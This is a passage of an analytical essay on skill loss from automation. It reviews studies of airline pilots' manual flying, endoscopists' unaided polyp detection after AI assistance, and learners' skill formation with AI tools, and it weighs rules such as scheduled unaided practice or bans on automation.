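Researchers who measured manual control more precisely found a greater loss of skill. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the second-in-command pilots. The captains had over four times as many flight hours but had made an average of only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. The researchers disabled the autopilot shortly before landing and had every pilot finish the approach on raw data. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits allowed in a pilot licensing test.

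The two groups also differed in age, rank and aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, with captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice mattered more than total flight hours or time since flight school. An experienced captain who rarely lands may therefore need more practice than a junior colleague who lands every day.

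This seems to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand control holds up well, but the two tests set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's teams recorded much smaller deviations. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and people who doubt their own flying may be less likely to volunteer. Pilots can probably still land safely by hand after years of heavy automation, but less precisely and with less margin for error in difficult conditions. But in an earlier study, *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

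A more recent study for the FAA, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), examined pilots' thinking skills after a complete break from flying. It tested 24 pilots in Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 simulators. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6–12 months earlier, and eight 12–24 months earlier. Each pilot flew seven scenarios on a route from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

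The pilots who had been away had more trouble remembering how the automatic systems worked together and where to find information in the flight computer. They were also a little slower to gather information and make estimates. When a controller asked for a change to the climb in one scenario, these pilots took 5–8 seconds longer to act. Even so, all 24 pilots flew stable approaches and landed. Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back five months later, and one had to break off the approach after setting the flaps too late.

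Half the pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits. The current pilots did no better than the others. Lubold and colleagues suggest that some skills may weaken through routine even in pilots who fly regularly, but these pilots may never have learned to program holds well. With eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also left out equipment failures, where Casner's pilots had some of their worst trouble.

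Much of the knowledge that faded in this study was about the automation itself, and flying by hand would not have preserved it. A pilot who has to reprogram a route at short notice needs practice using the computer.

The pilots did not always judge their own proficiency accurately. One who had been away for more than a year admitted having had "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". An airline that relies on pilots to ask for extra practice will therefore miss some of those who need it most.

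### Regulators encourage practice but rarely count it

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraging airlines to include manual flying in training and in ordinary flights. The agency cited an increase in manual handling errors. That July an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco, and investigators listed a lack of manual flying proficiency among the contributing factors.

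Three years after the alert, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA lacked an adequate process for assessing how well pilots flew by hand or monitored automation. The agency could not tell whether the alert had worked because it had not checked whether pilots were doing more manual flying, as AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* reported. Two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to the aviation news site 50skyshades.

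A second FAA alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was more detailed and urged airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and occasionally whole flights, when conditions allowed. By then the FAA had also required airline training to include manual flying exercises, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed.

In its 2017 alert, the FAA told airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. At five minutes of manual flying per flight, a pilot would need 120 flights a month to meet that quota, which would require major changes to how airlines operate. A fixed quota might also push a tired crew to switch off the autopilot in bad weather because the month was nearly over. The FAA preferred to leave the decision to the captain, who can take account of weather, traffic and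 fatigue. This is sensible for any particular flight, but it does not ensure that a pilot gets enough practice over a year.

European guidance is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. In its 2025 bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on normal flights. But it advises them to assess the conditions carefully, and contrasts this with the FAA's openness to extensive manual flight. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding directive.

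AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* reported a formal request from the FAA, and ICAO has since taken up the issue too. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reported that an ICAO-sponsored working group concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. ICAO's Pan-American safety group asks airlines to write policies that encourage manual practice, especially for crews of large long-haul aircraft, but does not set a minimum amount.

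In a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30% admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The respondents disagreed about whether some manual practice should be compulsory. Meanwhile, more automation is coming. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, and developers have shown it new cockpit systems.

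Airlines could measure how much their pilots fly by hand, because they already collect data from their aircraft to look for unsafe flying. The five-minute average comes from such data. But this monitoring also discourages practice. A pilot flying by hand is more likely to drift outside the normal limits, and comments in the Halldale survey describe pilots who keep the autopilot on to stay out of the safety department's reports. RASG-PA recommends allowing more variation when a pilot is practising. An airline that also used the data to enforce a quota for manual flying would need to convince pilots that a slightly untidy approach would not get them into trouble.

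### Two practice floors that bind

US federal rules do enforce one minimum for airline pilots. As Gan and Gan note, a pilot may serve on an airline flight only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days. An airline can check this easily from its records. But at the average of five minutes of manual flying per flight, a pilot could meet the minimum with about 15 minutes in three months. Pilots may also make these takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator.

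The rule sets a minimum for takeoff and landing practice, but does not require pilots to navigate without the computer or work out which instrument is wrong. Lubold and colleagues classed pilots as current if they met this rule. Those pilots were no better than the others at programming the hold, but they were more consistent in preparing the aircraft for landing, which is closer to what the rule requires pilots to practise.

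The rules for nuclear reactor operators cover more of the job. Besides working a minimum number of shifts each quarter, every licensed operator must pass an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, using a simulator where necessary. Working shifts keeps operators familiar with the plant, and the exercises cover emergencies that may never happen on a shift. The test can also identify operators who have worked the required shifts but lost the skill. Gan and Gan do not report evidence that these numbers are the right ones, and calculating how much practice is enough is a separate problem.

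### How far simulators can replace real flying

Some failures, such as the blockage of every airspeed probe, can reasonably be practised only in a simulator. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even computer-based simulators can help to maintain cognitive skills, and RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis in which Puentes reports that flying skill can recover to as much as 75% of proficiency after five minutes of practice. Pilots who had been away also got better at recalling information during Lubold's simulator sessions. A short refresher may therefore restore a good deal of skill, but a pilot in an emergency will not have five minutes to practise first.

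Existing simulator training has not kept every pilot proficient at manual flying. All the pilots in Haslbeck's 2014 study had four simulator sessions a year, yet a quarter of the long-haul captains flew outside licensing limits. Simulators may still be able to maintain this skill, because what pilots practise may matter more than how many sessions they have. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

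In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which teaches pilots to recognise those and little else. Crews who know that a session includes an engine failure are also waiting for it. Training for an event like Air France 447 would have to vary the faults and not announce them in advance.

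Sunjoo Advani, the training specialist who presented the Halldale survey, argues that simulators are too forgiving and that only real flights give pilots confidence amid live traffic, weather and fatigue. He bases this on experience rather than a controlled comparison. A good test would give similar pilots the same amount of manual practice time, either in a simulator or on normal flights, and then surprise both groups with the same failures.

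On present evidence, simulators are better for practising the diagnosis of rare faults. Frequent practice on ordinary flights has stronger support for hand control, and it places little burden on an airline when the weather is good and traffic is light. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest giving long-haul crews more short-haul flying, which would provide more landings without requiring manual flying on ocean crossings.

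### A ban on the autopilot in cruise

A strict rule would go much further than any of this. Pilots can hold an airliner straight and level, so they would have to do it by hand for the whole cruise. They can also navigate by radio beacon and set engine power, so the rule would ban most of what the flight computer and autothrottle do.

Restricting automation to tasks pilots cannot do would have some benefit. The Air France 447 crew would already have been flying by hand when they lost their speed readings, and would have known how the aircraft handled at that altitude. Hardly any pilots now practice flying by hand at cruising altitude. In an airline industry survey, only 1% of the answers about recent manual flying from Latin America and the Caribbean were for high-altitude cruise. Making pilots navigate for themselves would also exercise the skills that were weakest in Casner's tests.

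But hours of level flight would mainly exercise hand control, which seems to last fairly well without practice, and would give no extra practice at landing. Without the flight computer, pilots on real flights would make some of the navigation errors that Casner saw in the simulator, at least until they improved. Long periods at the controls would also tire them before the approach, when they most need to be alert.

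The rule would also give up large safety gains. EASA credits automation with making routine flying more precise, reducing opportunities for error and freeing crews to monitor the flight. RASG-PA cites Airbus figures showing lower fatal accident rates for newer generations of airliner. The newer aircraft also have better engines and warning systems, so the improvement is not all due to the autopilot. Still, no evidence suggests that hand-flying every cruise would build enough skill to make up for losing the autopilot.

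Flying by hand also limits how closely controllers can space aircraft. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where most airliners cruise, controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, and an aircraft needs automatic altitude-keeping to qualify for this spacing. EASA therefore tells airlines to consider altitude when they choose where pilots can practise. If every crew flew by hand, airlines would have to cruise lower, where jets burn more fuel, or controllers would have to return to the older spacing of 2,000 feet, which would cut the number of cruising levels in this band from 13 to seven.

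A supporter of the strict rule could reply that people cannot hold an altitude for hours accurately enough to fly safely with 1,000 feet between aircraft. The rule would then allow the autopilot, because its task would be beyond human ability. With 2,000 feet between aircraft, people could do the job, so the rule would ban the autopilot even though pilots' skill had not changed.

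## Colonoscopy with and without AI detection

Colonoscopy clinics record what each examination finds, so researchers can measure doctors' unaided performance on real patients instead of in a simulator, as they had to with pilots. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that after experienced doctors in Poland began using AI for some examinations, they detected fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. Most later studies have not found the same effect.

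### What the detection rate measures

An adenoma is a benign growth in the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer, usually over many years. To look for adenomas, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the colon and withdraws it slowly, checking behind the folds and removing any suspicious growths, or polyps. A laboratory then determines which polyps are adenomas.

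The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Removing an adenoma prevents the cancer it might have become, and an endoscopist with a low rate has probably missed some. Dutch researchers followed screening patients for up to ten years and found fewer later cancers where detection rates had been higher. This held even for cancers that appeared more than four years after the examination, which specialists had often attributed to new polyps, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*.

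The rate also depends heavily on the patients' age. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. A clinic's rate can therefore fall because it is seeing younger patients, even if its doctors are performing as well as before.

The AI analyses the video during the examination and draws a box on the screen around any tissue that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The software can mark only what the endoscopist brings into view with the camera, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove what it marks. Clinics that use it this way already follow a complement rule.

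### What happened in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced AI detection in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system switched on and off automatically on different days, so the appointment date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction so that doctors had time to get used to AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

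| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients found to have cancer | 6 | 8 |

Only the fall in the detection rate was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres and rose for only four endoscopists. On days with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734).

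*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticisms, including the objection that a real loss of skill should have reduced the other measures too. This objection is only partly convincing. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, held steady. But they tend to be larger and easier to see, so an endoscopist who had become slightly less skilled might still find them while missing small ones.

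### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. The researchers could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination because they did not know it for more than a third of patients.

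The results on AI days suggest that something else had changed. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the same group had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps at all, either the doctors had got worse by more than it could make up for, or something had lowered detection both with and without AI. Lower-risk patients or rushed procedures would have had that effect. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* raised the doubled workload as a possible cause. Busy endoscopists may withdraw the camera faster, but the study had no data on withdrawal times.

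The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off, and may have paid less attention on those days. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that people who rely on a machine become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from AI. An endoscopist who has only stopped concentrating could recover at once, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

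The short timescale makes a change in attention a more likely explanation than lost skill. The study counted 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 39 per endoscopist. That count excludes screening examinations and the early procedures at each centre, so the true exposure was higher, but it was still small compared with the thousands of colonoscopies in a career. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an ordinary change over time is unlikely because experienced doctors' skills rarely shift within a few months. The same argument makes a sudden loss of skill unlikely.

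Chance may have contributed too. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if their rates in the first three months had been high by chance. Most of the overall decline came from the five female endoscopists, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's combined rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Doctors who wrote to the journal focused less on these problems than on what hospitals should do. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some of the change might be "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In a second letter, printed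 alongside the first, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to serrated lesions, a different type of precancerous growth that the Polish detection rate left out. The Polish researchers agreed that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

### Were earlier trials comparing AI with deskilled doctors?

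Randomised trials had generally found that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but they suggest that part of this gain may not be real. In many trials, the same doctors worked with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI made them worse at unaided colonoscopy, the comparison group received worse care than it would have before the trial, which inflated the difference between the groups.

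The Polish figures show how this could happen. Suppose the AI is on in a share *a* of procedures. The average detection rate is then

25.3*a* + 22.4(1 − *a*) = 22.4 + 2.9*a*

With AI used in about 53% of colonoscopies, as in the study, the average detection rate is 24.0%. If the AI is always on, the rate is 25.3%, still below the original 28.4%. A trial limited to the later months would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI, even though detection was lower than before anyone used it.

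But subtracting this apparent loss from the gains in other trials would not give a net effect. The 28.4% comes from earlier months and different patients, so the gap between it and the later figures also reflects whatever else changed that winter. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing similar patients over the same period, but it cannot detect a decline that affects all its doctors. The 2.9-point gap could also be due to chance in samples of this size. And the formula treats 22.4% as fixed, although if AI does erode skill, the unaided rate should depend on how often doctors use AI. Without AI, that rate would presumably return to 28.4%.

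Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the idea that comparison groups were deskilled is hard to support without examining each trial's design. A better test needs a comparison group of doctors who do not use AI at all, and the US Veterans Health Administration has since provided one. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices and 97 that had to wait. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that had to wait.

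AI could not have deskilled doctors at facilities that did not have it, so the gain at the equipped facilities was not a false one caused by deskilling in the comparison group, the problem raised by the Polish study. The figures for the equipped facilities also include colonoscopies in which the doctor left the device off, so they already reflect any decline in unaided work there, and those facilities still did better. The study cannot show whether such a decline took place, because it has no record of which procedures used AI. About three-quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter worried about relying on it too much.

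Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In Denmark, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reported adenoma detection rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without, among 795 patients. A larger trial of 1,373 patients, reported in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, found almost no difference, at 54.7% and 53.9%. Its abstract suggests that AI adds little where endoscopists already find most adenomas. However, even doctors who started with rates above 65% improved in the veterans' study, which does not fit that explanation.

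### Later tests of unaided performance

The closest follow-up to the Polish work comes from Norway and shares an author, Yuichi Mori. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

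The six experienced endoscopists scored 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced ones rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then scored 36.3% without it. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the patients, that last score was no different from their starting point. Neither group had measurably lost or gained skill. The study could not rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors, but its results would be hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish estimate, as far as the two measures are comparable.

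Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect might exist only while AI is available and fade afterwards, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, in which case removing it would not make them worse. It did not improve their results, and some endoscopists found its sound disturbing.

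A Japanese study is harder to explain in either of these ways, because its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish ones did. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at one hospital, where the researchers had installed AI in half the examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors might also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

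Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it (31 versus 16), although the two groups of patients were the same size. They suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres. Doctors would be unlikely to miss tumours that size with or without AI, so the groups had probably differed at the outset.

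That reply is plausible, but Henry and East's wider point about the detection rate still holds. The rate predicts later cancers probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI can raise it by marking tiny adenomas that were already in view, without making the inspection more thorough. AI may therefore not reduce later cancers, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it does, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

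In American health records, the share of patients with a cancer that appeared between six months and three years after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% in 2015–2019 to 0.11% in 2022–2025, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). AI may not explain the drop, because the researchers compared two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI, and much else in colonoscopy improved between those periods. Three years had also not yet passed for people examined in 2025, so some of their cancers may not have appeared yet.

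Outside colonoscopy, the evidence of deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes clinicians who plan radiotherapy becoming less sharp at making and checking plans by hand. It tested this in an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of planners made a plan without AI.

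The evidence on automation bias is better in radiology. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI gave a false all-clear (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI wrongly cleared a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, dropped from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). The test contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would meet. Still, the readers could find many of the same cancers unaided, so keeping them in practice would not obviously have helped.

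### Scheduled work without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in routine work or on a simulator, and to track each doctor's results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, with formal tests of competence. Dominitz worries that trainees might otherwise learn to look for the AI's green boxes instead of polyps, a form of never-skilling.

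Such a rule would be easy to enforce. The Polish centres' equipment switched itself on and off by date, so nobody had to rely on doctors' honesty, and an inspector could check the settings. It is less clear whether the rule would work. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If the fall was real deskilling, working without AI about half the time did not prevent it. In Japan, performance held steady or improved under a similar arrangement. Neither study compared doctors who had AI-free sessions with doctors who had none.

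Unaided results are also hard to track. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists did about 34 each in three months. A large clinic could check its staff as a group, but it would take years to tell whether one doctor had got worse. A test on recorded videos with known polyps might be quicker, though doctors who know they are being tested will probably concentrate harder than usual.

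AI-off days also have a downside for patients. Veterans' hospitals perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If AI raises detection by 4.2 percentage points, as it did at the facilities that received it, doctors would find adenomas in about 2,000 fewer patients a year if they turned it off one day in five. Practising on a simulator instead would avoid these missed detections.

### Taking the AI away

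A strict rule would bar hospitals from using AI to find polyps, because endoscopists can find them. The American study deserves more weight than the Polish one because it is much larger and its comparison group had never used the devices. On its figures, a ban across the veterans' hospitals would leave about 10,000 more patients a year with no adenoma found. Taken at face value, the Polish figures would instead support the ban, since detection was higher before AI was introduced than afterwards, even on days when AI was used.

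Many of those adenomas would be tiny and would never have become cancer, so that number overstates the harm from the ban. The ban might also spare some patients unnecessary treatment. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. But the veterans' study found no increase in the removal of harmless tissue.

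The same rule would end the use of AI in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms, according to epocrates. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reported that cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. A hospital that gave up AI to keep its radiologists in practice would accept worse screening now to guard against a loss of skill that nobody has yet measured well.

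Some doctors would reply that medicine loses skills all the time and patients are better off for it. Surgeons used to remove gallbladders by open surgery, through a long cut in the abdomen. Most now use keyhole surgery, working through small cuts with a camera, and their patients recover faster. Younger surgeons have done far fewer open operations than their teachers had at the same age, but hardly anyone would return to routine open surgery to give them practice.

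Surgeons still sometimes have to open the abdomen when a keyhole operation runs into heavy bleeding or scarring hides the anatomy. The open operations that remain therefore include some of the hardest, and they can fall to a surgeon who has done few of them, which is Bainbridge's problem again. Hospitals can reduce this problem by calling in a colleague with more experience of open surgery, or by training on simulators, without giving up keyhole surgery for other patients.

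Losing some skill at spotting polyps would be less dangerous in one respect. If the AI breaks down, the clinic can postpone the appointment or continue with a somewhat lower detection rate, and no patient will bleed to death as a result. But while a surgeon knows at once when a keyhole operation has gone wrong, an endoscopist who misses a polyp that the AI also failed to mark gets no warning, and the patient may not find out for years.

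## Programmers, students and support staff learning with AI

The Polish endoscopists had each done thousands of colonoscopies before they began using AI, so they had a skill to lose. Beginners who use AI may never gain the skills they are trying to learn, a danger known as never-skilling.

Beginners are especially exposed to automation because their work needs little experience and a senior colleague can check it quickly, so it is also easy to hand to AI. Yet people become experts by doing this work. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that juniors doing routine tasks beside experts gain tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has managed to write down. Railway firemen learned to drive trains this way. Ide cites a finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after generative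 AI arrived, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychological research showing that recalling facts, checking one's work and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. An AI assistant that removes this effort could improve a beginner's work while teaching them less.

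### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

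The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. People need debugging skills to check code written by AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25.

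Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with it. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them required learning an idea that the quiz later tested. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned more. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of errors.

They also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted most of them into six groups.

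| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
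| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. So half the AI users seem to have learned as much as they would have without it, and the other half learned far less. But people chose how to use the AI, and better programmers may simply ask better questions. People who retyped the AI's code did no better than those who pasted it in.

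The quiz came right after the exercise, so it did not measure what the programmers remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study Trio. A new employee would have more reason to learn it, but might also have a deadline.

### Two AI tutors for school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two designs of AI tutor in a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial included about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

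In each session, students first practised with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another had GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with different instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers contributed to those instructions, and the tutor gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam alone, without notes, textbook or AI.

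| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful. Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" in practice and then did worse without it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, and students who used it more than doubled their practice scores. But as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, it did not significantly improve their exam results.

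The trial assigned the tools at random, so it is much better evidence on design than the comparison of the programmers' six groups. It is less clear which part of the design mattered, because teachers' advice might have helped students even if the tutor had also given away answers.

### Support agents when the tool was down

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions about business software by text chat. An AI suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents and close to zero for the best ones. New agents with AI performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

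Those gains could have come from the suggestions alone, without the agents learning anything. But when the AI failed, sometimes for minutes or hours, agents still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived. Agents who had used the AI for only a month were barely faster during an outage, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* adds that these agents kept outperforming colleagues who had never had the AI.

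This is weaker evidence than a planned test. During outages, chats were about 15–25% shorter than before, compared with only 10–15% when the AI was working. The AI is unlikely to have helped more when it was off, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had data only on how long those chats took, not on whether agents solved the customer's problem. That matters because service can improve without more problems getting solved, as it did in an Alibaba field experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

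Support agents who had closely followed the AI's suggestions in their first month got faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement. By contrast, the programmers who relied on the AI most learned the least.

### Why the results differ

Tsipursky suggests the difference comes from what people did with the AI's answer. A support agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can soon try it again in another chat. A student who copies a solution can skip the thinking the exercise was for. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the agents' behaviour. They followed only 38% of suggestions on average, so they were not just passing on whatever the AI wrote.

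The support agents and the students also had different help without AI. Before the AI arrived, the agents' training consisted of brief weekly coaching, often from managers who told them to work faster without explaining how. The students without AI had textbooks and lesson notes designed to teach them. An AI that passes on the best agents' habits is a bigger improvement on poor coaching than on a decent mathematics lesson.

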